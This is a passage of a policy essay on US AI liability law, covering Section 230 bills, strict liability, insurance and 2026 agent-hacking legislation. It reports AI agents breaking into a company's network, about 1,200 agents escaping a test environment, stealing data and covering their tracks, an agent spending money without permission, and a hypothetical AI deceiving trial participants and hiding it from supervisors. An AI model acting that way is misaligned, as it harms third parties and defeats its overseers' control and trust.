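The second clause defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company could lose protection over a tool that had not generated anything. A literal reading of "and" would exclude a chatbot that produces only text, though a court would almost certainly read it as "or". The bill has no compute threshold, so it would treat a hobbyist's forum that runs a small open-weight model the same way as OpenAI.

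The bill keeps one protection, subsection (c)(2)(A), which covers services that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. A website that deleted a post could still use this defense, even if AI made the decision. But the bill does not keep the neighboring subsection, which protects companies that give others tools to block such material. A parental-control app that used a language model to recognize violent websites could lose that protection, which seems odd for a bill its sponsors promoted as a way to protect children.

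### A lost defense is not a right to sue

Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that the bill would "allow people to sue companies" over harm from generative AI. This is true only for people who already have a claim that Section 230 would block. The bill does not create new grounds for suing developers, which would have to come from other laws.

One of Hawley's own examples shows the difference. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that he was not in love with his wife and should leave her. If he had sued, S. 1993 would have prevented Microsoft from using Section 230 as a defense. But he would have lost anyway because, as Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* pointed out, it is not illegal for a chatbot to give bad advice about a marriage.

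### The musician's libel and the chatbot's libel

The bill's opponents gave a harder example in a letter to Senate leaders, which the R Street Institute (2023) signed and published. A musician writes lyrics that tell damaging lies about a real person, then uses an AI tool to turn them into a song with a synthetic voice. Although the musician wrote all the lies, the song "involves" generative AI, so S. 1993 would take away the tool provider's protection.

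The victim would still have to prove libel, including that the provider was at fault. That would be difficult if the tool sings whatever lyrics it receives and the company doesn't know they are false. The provider would probably win, but only after paying for a longer lawsuit.

If a voter asks a chatbot to summarize a city council member's career and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction, S. 1993 would treat the chatbot's company exactly like the music company. Yet the chatbot's company has much more responsibility for the false statement, because the voter did not ask for a lie and no website contains one. The bill would probably change little in this case, since Section 230 is unlikely to protect an invented conviction anyway, so its clearest effect would be on the music company, which deserves less blame.

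Narrower wording could separate the two cases. Congress could deny protection only to the extent that the provider's AI created the part of the content that makes it unlawful. The results would probably be as follows:

| Case | Section 230 today | S. 1993 | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool sings a musician's own libelous lyrics | Probably protected | Not protected | Protected |
| A chatbot invents a libel that nobody requested | Probably not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
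| A user asks for a lie, and the chatbot supplies the details | Unclear | Not protected | Unclear |
| A language model recommends a user's libelous post | Usually protected, though courts disagree | Not protected | Protected |

The third case would remain difficult. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to assume that the actor Tony Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. ChatGPT invents a rare allergy and labels the story as fiction, but the malicious user could then publish it without the label. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Miers told the magazine that it is hard to justify holding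 a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Congress could write that limit into the exception, but courts would then have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

The narrower wording is also close to the test that courts already use, so it would mostly confirm existing law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concludes that Congress should leave the question alone for now. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) argues that courts will draw a clearer line case by case than a statute could. That line would protect a company whose AI gathers existing information, even if it is libelous, but not one whose AI fabricates something harmful. A short statute could still help by stating that a model's inventions are not somebody else's information, so that victims would not have to argue the point in every state.

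### The coalition letter

Ten organizations and one individual signed the letter, which went to Senators Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell on December 11, 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology joined the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. The other organizations were TechFreedom, the Copia Institute and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. The individual was Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum.

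Critics objected mainly to the bill's breadth. They thought its definition of generative AI could include autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps grammar checkers. A social network that offered such tools, or used AI to recommend and moderate posts, might become liable for nearly everything its users wrote. This objection is somewhat overstated for writing tools. If a user ignores the grammar checker, the conduct behind a libel claim does not obviously involve it. But the network often can't tell whether its tool helped write a post, because users save and copy text. The objection is stronger for recommendation and moderation, since those systems may process every post.

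The signatories also worried about the cost of weak lawsuits. Section 230 lets a judge dismiss many cases before the sides exchange documents and question witnesses. Suppose an early dismissal costs a company $50,000 and a full defense costs $1 million. Under S. 1993, a plaintiff with a hopeless case could allege that AI was somehow involved and offer to settle for $200,000, and the company would save money by paying. A small forum could not afford many such settlements, though OpenAI could.

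S. 1993 also raised concerns about state law. A Texas bill of March 2023 would have made online services liable for letting residents see information that helps them get abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against a service that used generative AI, at least until a court decided whether the law violated the First Amendment.

The letter also pointed out a strange result of protecting users but not providers. If Section 230 covers chatbot output, a person who manipulates ChatGPT into writing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. The sponsors could have fixed this easily, but they would have had to rewrite the main clause to fix the overly broad word "involves".

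### Hawley and Cruz on the Senate floor

Two days later, on December 13, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to remove the bill from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately. The Congressional Record (2023) contains the whole exchange. Hawley said that technology companies enjoyed a "sweetheart deal" that no other industry had. He said a chatbot had asked a user who wanted to die why he had not done it sooner, and that the man then killed himself. He argued that the bill contained no regulation and would only let parents go to court on the same terms as anybody else.

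He also said that company witnesses had all told the Judiciary Committee they did not think Section 230 covered their AI. The point was effective in debate because companies that do not claim a protection have little basis to object to losing it. But it also suggested that the bill was less necessary than Hawley claimed, at least for chatbots.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, objected because the committee had not debated or amended the bill, or heard testimony about its effects. He contrasted the bill with an earlier change to Section 230, aimed at websites that profited from sex trafficking, which had attracted 70 Senate cosponsors and passed with only two votes against. Cruz also feared that the bill would threaten America's lead over China in AI. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, over 14 times the investment in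 Chinese AI companies.

Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted companies to lose its protection when they censored users. S. 1993 would not have done this. It expressly kept the protection for removing objectionable material in good faith, which was the part of Section 230 most closely connected to his complaint.

Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once recommended opening the courts instead of micromanaging technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he still favored using liability, but in a targeted way, and that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company would not be prudent. Hawley answered that he wanted equal treatment, not extra liability. He said that Johnson & Johnson stopped putting asbestos in its baby powder when it faced lawsuits over it. Parents who sued AI companies might win or lose, he said, but they would at least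 get a hearing.

Cruz's procedural objection was sound, because six months had passed without a hearing on a bill that could affect most large websites. His economic objection was weaker, because investment figures do not show how much of the money depended on Section 230, and the companies had told Hawley they were not relying on it.

### What courts have done without the bill

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot's harmful conversations with a minor, the judge found it plausible that Character.AI owed users a duty of care. The case contradicted Hawley's statement to the Senate that a parent could do nothing in court if a chatbot recommended suicide to a child. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that the claims concerned the chatbot's design rather than the publication of someone else's words. Character.AI had not used Section 230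 as a defense, according to Fortune (2025). The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Libel cases have followed a similar course. In May 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary libel law and ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT made false statements about a radio host, Mark Walters. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary libel precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck had dropped a similar case against Meta.

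Section 230 has mattered more when a platform adds AI to somebody else's content. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two cases about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook, both decided by a federal judge in California on March 24, 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false text and made some of the images, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred their claims.

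In June the judge who had earlier ruled for the plaintiffs in *Bouck* dismissed the case because a federal securities law barred it. If Meta had helped write the lies that persuaded people to buy shares, the claim amounted to securities fraud, and the victims could not bring it under state law. Under S. 1993, they would have won the first argument more quickly but still lost the case.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers writing for the firm Katten, think the judge was wrong about Section 230. They argue that an AI tool is as neutral as a blank text box because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. But a text box does not add claims. If a scammer types "high weekly returns" and the tool writes three new sentences promising them, the company has supplied part of the lie.

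In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another California decision, X kept its Section 230 protection even though it used generative AI to moderate content, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. S. 1993 would probably have changed that result, leaving X to show that it had acted in good faith. This supports the coalition's prediction about moderation tools.

Lawsuits over xAI's Grok chatbot may test the middle ground. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reports that the case could test Section 230. A user supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok allegedly made the illegal part. A separate proposed class action also concerns Grok's sexualized images, and xAI was still trying to move it to Texas in the summer of 2026, according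 to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not immunity from being sued. A trial judge can still dismiss a case early because of Section 230, but if the judge refuses, the company normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal, perhaps after years of expense. The ruling makes Section 230 somewhat less valuable to every online service, with or without AI, and weakens the early dismissal that the coalition had wanted to preserve.

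### Would the bill matter in a catastrophe?

Section 230 concerns published information, but the worst AI accidents may not involve any. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July 2026, the harm came from the models' actions. A victim of such an attack would not need to treat OpenAI as a publisher in order to sue, so S. 1993 would not help. The bill would probably not help with open-weight models either, because both it and Section 230 apply to online services. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the company that published the weights may not be providing any online service.

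The bill could matter if a chatbot gave someone instructions for a weapon. If the model had copied them from a published paper, its developer could argue that another person provided the information, as with a search engine. Suppose the developer expects such cases to cost it $10 million in damages, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Section 230 would block them. It would then expect to pay $8 million and might reject a safeguard that costs $9 million. Without the defense, it would expect to pay the full $10 million, so the safeguard would be worth buying. This assumes that the victims would otherwise win, which is harder for them than overcoming Section 230.

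A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University shows the bill's limits. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on the First Amendment, a defense the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. S. 1993 would have removed none of these defenses. The bill is therefore a minor measure against catastrophic risk, although it would have settled uncertainty about libel and other harmful speech.

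### From an exception for AI to full repeal

S. 1993 lapsed with the 118th Congress in January 2025. That December, Hawley and Blumenthal joined Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin and six others in sponsoring a much broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025). It would phase out Section 230 over two years, according to KXCV (2026). Nobody would then need to decide whether a claim "involves" generative AI. But the bill would also remove the protection from websites that don't use AI, which strengthens the coalition's objections about small forums and state censorship.

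Hawley has made more progress with a narrower bill, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Unlike S. 1993, it specifies what a company must not do, which is much closer to the targeted approach Cruz had asked for.

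## Strict liability and other new grounds for suing developers

Even without Section 230, an injured person needs a legal ground for suing an AI developer, usually under state tort law, which covers injuries and property damage. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of April 2024 would have added a much stronger federal ground. Several bills and drafts since 2025 would expand liability less than the model bill, and one would protect developers instead.

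### What a victim has to prove today

Most claims would begin with negligence. The legal publication Lawfare explains that everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A frontier developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not just to its customers.

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and shuts down a hospital for a week. The hospital loses $40 million. To recover the money from the chatbot's developer, it would have to prove that:

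- the developer owed it a duty of care;
- the developer was careless, for example because it skipped a filter that its competitors use;
- the attack would not have succeeded without that carelessness;
- the attack was a foreseeable result of it;
- the loss is of a kind that courts compensate.

Carelessness is hard to prove because most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers and there is little settled practice to compare the developer's conduct with. Industry standards can strongly influence how courts judge carelessness, according to Lawfare, so the VET AI Act's guidelines could have helped plaintiffs even though they were voluntary.

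Causation may be even harder to prove. A plaintiff in a civil case must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If such attacks succeed 30 percent of the time without the chatbot's help and 50 percent of the time with it, the chatbot accounts for 20 of every 50 successes, or 40 percent. On those numbers alone, the hospital and every other victim would lose, including the 40 percent who were harmed because of the chatbot. Statistics alone can prove causation only if the model more than doubles the success rate. Chat logs might show exactly what the criminal learned, but the developer has no logs when people run an open-weight model on their own machines.

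Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise sequence of events. A developer that tests its models for hacking would struggle to argue that ransomware was unforeseeable. In 2023 it would have had a better argument that it could not foresee a model hacking without being asked, but that argument became much weaker after OpenAI's models did this in July 2026.

A third party's deliberate crime can also relieve a defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. The Institute for Law & AI told Senator Schumer's working group that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. It also warned that courts, which can only decide the cases in front of them, might respond slowly and penalize the wrong parties.

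Even a plaintiff who proves all of this may recover nothing if the loss is purely financial, because negligence law generally does not compensate for such losses. A patient injured during the shutdown could sue, but the hospital's caterer, who lost a week's sales, probably could not.

Another ground for suing is product liability, which covers manufacturing flaws, defective designs and inadequate warnings. Lawyers often call it strict liability, but in many states a plaintiff who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to proving carelessness. That is hard when even the developer may not know which of a model's billions of parameters caused the behavior.

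Courts have also long doubted whether software is a product. In *Garcia*, the Florida case about a chatbot and a minor, the judge let a product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. The article adds that a chatbot can become harmful after launch, and that blame is difficult to divide because the developer, the data suppliers, the deployer and the user may all have contributed.

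### What the model bill would have changed

The Center for AI Policy's model bill is best known for its permits, but it also had a long section on civil liability. Mowshowitz lists that section's main provisions, which would have helped the hospital as follows.

| Provision | Effect on the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | The developer could not argue that it owed the hospital nothing |
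| Strict liability | The hospital would not have to prove carelessness |
| Joint and several liability | The hospital could collect the whole $40 million from any one of the responsible parties |
| Private right of action | The hospital could sue under the federal statute instead of relying on its state's tort law |
| Public right of action | Officials could sue too, which matters most when thousands of people each lose a little |
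| Punitive damages | A court could award more than the hospital lost |
| No open-source defense | The developer could not escape liability because it had given the model away |
| No defense of unforeseeable misalignment | The developer could not escape liability because it had not expected the model to misbehave |

Joint and several liability might matter most in practice. Suppose a jury awards $40 million and assigns 80 percent of the blame to the criminal, who has disappeared, and 20 percent to the developer. Many states would limit the developer's share to $8 million. Under the model bill, the developer would owe the full $40 million and could try to recover $32 million from the criminal, but would bear that loss if he were never found.

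Strict liability would not solve the problem of causation. The hospital would still have to show that the chatbot probably caused the harm, and it would lose because the chance is only 40 percent. Congress could instead make a developer pay 40 percent of every such victim's loss, so that its payments would match, on average, the harm it causes.

The bill also made an exception for "bona fide error". In other federal statutes, such as the one on debt collection, this phrase protects a company that made an unintentional mistake despite having reasonable procedures to prevent it. If courts read the exception the same way here, the hospital would still have to argue about how careful the developer had been. Even with this exception, Mowshowitz, who supports strict civil liability in principle, suspected that the section went too far and expected a compromise.

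The Future of Life Institute proposed a more graduated plan to the Senate that June. It wanted strict liability only for the most advanced general-purpose systems, arguing that reasonable care cannot remove risks nobody can anticipate. For systems one step below, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved it had been careful. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which has the evidence. Specialized systems would stay under their fields' existing rules.

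### Why economists like strict liability

Under negligence law, a company that has taken reasonable care does not have to pay for the harm it still causes. Suppose a developer has installed every sensible safeguard on a new model and expects to earn $300 million from it, but the model will still cause $500 million in harm on average. The developer would release the model under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it would wait or build something safer. Strict liability therefore affects whether a company undertakes a project as well as how carefully it does so.

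Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applied this reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts already apply strict liability to such activities, such as blasting with explosives. But Weil's main concern was a disaster so large that no court could make the developer pay for it.

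### Harms larger than a company can pay

If a firm worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $500 million on average but the firm only $5 million. A firm that cared only about money would skip the safeguard, however strict the liability rule.

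#### Compulsory insurance

One way to narrow the gap is to make developers buy insurance. If the law required a policy that pays the first $100 billion of damage, the insurer would have to charge about $100 million, plus its costs and profit. A safeguard that halves the risk should cut the premium by about $50 million, and the firm would also save the $5 million from before. The firm would then buy the $50 million safeguard, because it would save $55 million. The insurer would also want to inspect the firm's safety work, and unlike most auditors, it would lose its own money if it were too lenient.

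Under the model bill, the new agency could have made insurance a condition of a permit, and it would have scored each applicant's plan for getting it. Mowshowitz strongly approved. But a $100 billion policy would cover only a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, so a firm that held one would still skip a $200 million safeguard that is well worth its price to the public. A policy for the full $1 trillion would require roughly all the capital of America's property and casualty insurers. If the disaster happened, an insurer that had sold such a policy would go bankrupt along with the firm.

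Insurers also need to know the odds to set premiums. They price car insurance using millions of past accidents, but there are no past cases of an AI catastrophe. An insurer that thinks the chance is 1 in 100 will charge ten times as much as one that thinks it is 1 in 1,000, and the firm will choose the cheaper policy. If every insurer refuses to cover the risk, compulsory insurance will act as a ban, even though no official chose to impose one.

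Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, and it caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But a pool of that size would cover less than 2 percent of the damage in the example.

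#### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's more unusual proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors, and the participants become seriously ill. The company can pay for those injuries. But a more capable system with the same disposition might have done something far worse, and the company was lucky to learn of the problem this way.

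In a real incident with some of these features, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger losses.

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without either, in amounts that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. In the example, strict liability leaves $990 million of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $20 million accident. To cover the $990 million, a court would have to award $9.9 billion in punitive damages after that accident, which is nearly everything the firm owns. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 in 20, the award would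 have to be $19.8 billion, which the firm could not pay. The method therefore works only when warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

An award of $9.9 billion would also be 495 times the victims' actual loss. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and that juries may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. Nine times the loss is $180 million, which adds only $18 million to the firm's expected costs. A statute could authorize larger awards, but courts might still reduce them because these limits come from the Constitution.

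Another condition is that the same precautions must prevent both kinds of accident. If a company can stop its agents from overspending with a simple payment cap, punishing it when they overspend will lead it to cap payments but do little to stop agents from escaping human control.

Compulsory insurance looks more practical than punitive damages, because it does not depend on a warning accident or conflict with the limits on those damages. Neither helps with a disaster that leaves no courts or plaintiffs. Liability can address that risk only through claims over smaller accidents that might come first.

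### Lawsuits come after the disaster

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful before anything goes wrong, but how careful depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. If its managers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 1,000, even unlimited liability would give them a thousandth of the right incentive. An outside examination before release could correct that estimate. OpenAI already faced ordinary negligence law in July 2026, and its models still broke into another company. Stricter liability might have made it more careful, but the incident is a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

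Victims also have to discover that an AI system harmed them. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI companies have no legal duty to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Mandatory incident reports would therefore make liability more effective.

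#### Small firms and open models

Liability without compulsory insurance is easier on small firms. If the firm in the example were worth $100 million instead of $10 billion, its expected payment would be at most $100,000. It would have even less reason to buy the safeguard, and a large developer might move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. An insurance requirement would remove this advantage, but the premium could keep small firms out of the market. Excluding them seems justified if the model could cause a catastrophe, because victims would bear any losses the firm could not pay for, but it would be hard to justify for a tax chatbot.

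A narrow law could therefore meet much of the objection. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for state legislatures that would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. Frontier developers would be strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the bill would exempt deployers, distributors, end users, universities and several other groups.

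The same bill would be harder on open-weight developers. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if the harm came from somebody else's modified version. Supporters can reply that the developer chose to give up control of the model, but it also gives away most of the model's benefits. If an open model brings the public $2 billion in benefits and $200 million in expected harm, while its developer earns $50 million, strict liability would stop a release that is good for the public. A company that sells access has less of this problem because it collects more of the benefits. This is a serious argument for treating moderately capable open models leniently, though it weakens as the possible harm grows.

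#### Users who misuse a model

In principle the criminal should pay for the attack on the hospital, but he may never be found, and he almost certainly does not have $40 million. If he alone were liable, the hospital would bear the loss, even though it could do less than the developer to prevent the misuse.

By contrast, a bank that gives an AI agent too much access to its accounts can pay for the loss and could have restricted the agent cheaply. If the developer had to cover the whole loss, banks would have less reason to be careful. A good rule would make each party liable for the risks it can best control, and make the developer cover a user's share only when the user cannot pay. Joint and several liability does roughly this, provided the developer can recover the bank's share afterwards.

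#### Judges and juries

A jury deciding whether a developer's alignment methods were reasonable will hear opposing experts describe a science that even they do not fully understand. The jurors will also know that the accident happened, which makes almost any precaution look obvious. Juries already decide similar questions about drugs and aircraft, although those industries have federal standards to guide them. But Ohm told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call.

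He also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make jurors' task easier because they would not have to judge the developer's methods. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which can be just as technical. But a mistake about causation would affect only who pays, whereas a mistake about reasonable care could lead a whole industry to adopt the wrong safeguards.

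### Dean Ball's exchange: certification for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy writer Dean Ball proposes giving developers less liability in return for more oversight. A developer could choose to be examined by a private body that the government authorizes and supervises. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

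The government could authorize several such bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants to certify companies instead of individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly.

If the developer in the hospital case had a certificate, the hospital could not sue it over the criminal's attack. But Ball's protection would presumably not cover a model that breaks into a network without anyone's instruction, because that is not customer misuse. This would give developers a strong reason to work on loss of control, the risk that the Romney bill left out.

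The plan addresses the objection about courts fairly well, since specialists would set the standard of care before an accident instead of a jury setting it afterwards. The objection about victims largely remains, because the hospital would get nothing from the developer. Congress could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund.

Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but a developer that stands to lose billions in lawsuits has much more reason to seek a lenient certifier than one that only wants a good report. The House's FRONTIER Act of 2026 would instead give the private verifiers immunity from many lawsuits, while developers could still be sued.

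The exchange also depends on how much liability developers face without it. If a company expects to pay $10 million in misuse claims under existing law, it will not accept certification that costs $30 million. If Congress adopted strict liability and the expected claims rose to $100 million, most companies would volunteer for certification. Ball's plan and the model bill's liability section are therefore more compatible than their politics suggest. States are trying the two approaches separately. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI, and others that would offer a safe harbor (protection from suits) to companies that follow risk standards such as NIST's.

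### The AI LEAD Act: AI as a product

On September 29, 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, the same day as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over harm the systems cause, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The sponsors wanted to give companies a reason to design safe systems instead of rushing to market.

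Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds on which a plaintiff could sue a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. The strict liability is narrower than the model bill's. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that it applies to unreasonably dangerous defects that were present when the developer deployed the system. The hospital would therefore have to show that the chatbot was defective, and it might lose if nobody knew how to build a safer one. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its 2026 bill calls proof of a defect "a significant hurdle." That bill would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without such proof.

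The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would ease this burden in two ways. A plaintiff could win without showing a reasonable alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances of the harm. For example, a family whose child's homework chatbot encouraged self-harm would not have to find the faulty parameters, because well-made homework chatbots do not do that. Such an inference would help much less in a ransomware case, because a model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

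The bill's definition of harm, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy, includes financial and reputational injury as well as physical injury and severe emotional distress. That would help many victims who cannot recover under ordinary negligence law, perhaps including the caterer.

A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would void contract terms that waive a person's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Individuals, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, so a plaintiff would normally have to pursue the developer first.

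Barnes & Thornburg note that the bill covers any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or help people make them. It would apply to a ten-person company's hiring tool as well as to GPT-6, so the objection about small firms applies more strongly to it than to any proposal limited to frontier models. The bill also does not require insurance, so the expected payment for the firm with the trillion-dollar risk would still be at most $10 million.

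### The RISE Act: protection when a professional is in charge

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had instead proposed limiting developers' liability through the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works, including its known limitations.

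Lummis reasoned that licensed professionals should be ultimately responsible for their advice and decisions, NBC News reported. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. According to the Senate text, it would override state-law claims, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

If a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but not the developer. The malpractice claim might also fail if the tool had been right 99 percent of the time and a careful radiologist would have trusted it. The patient would then get nothing. This arrangement works best when professionals can check the tool's answers, and it becomes less fair as the tools become more accurate than the professionals.

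The RISE Act would have little effect on catastrophic risks because it covers professionals who use AI to serve clients, not criminals or runaway agents. It matters to frontier safety mainly as a test of the same bargain as Ball's, though it calls only for disclosure rather than the outside examination Ball proposes.

### Hacking by AI agents: the proposals of 2026

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). By the fall, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, liability had also become the Trump administration's preferred answer to safety concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White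 House's lead AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

It is doubtful that existing law is strong enough. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be, and legal experts questioned whether cybersecurity and product liability laws would cover such cases. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. On October 9 the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair all the harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

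Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by October 1 to settle part of the question, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ohm had told the senators that such laws may fail against AI agents because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard Congress wrote for human criminals.

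According to 葉, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, but it failed to take reasonable precautions against this. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

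This rule would make developers liable for negligence, not strictly liable. Every leading model can now hack, so a developer could hardly deny knowing that its own model can, and most cases would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. That standard is sensible for damages but low for prison sentences, since criminal law usually requires at least recklessness. Senators could keep the negligence standard for civil suits and set a higher one for criminal charges.

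The case discussed most at the hearing was what witnesses called the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. OpenAI was both developer and operator of the agents, so it could not blame a customer. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not require a prosecutor to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Unlike the Romney bill, it would apply to a model that the company had not released. But it covers only hacking, so if an agent helped someone make a toxin, the victims would have to rely on other laws.

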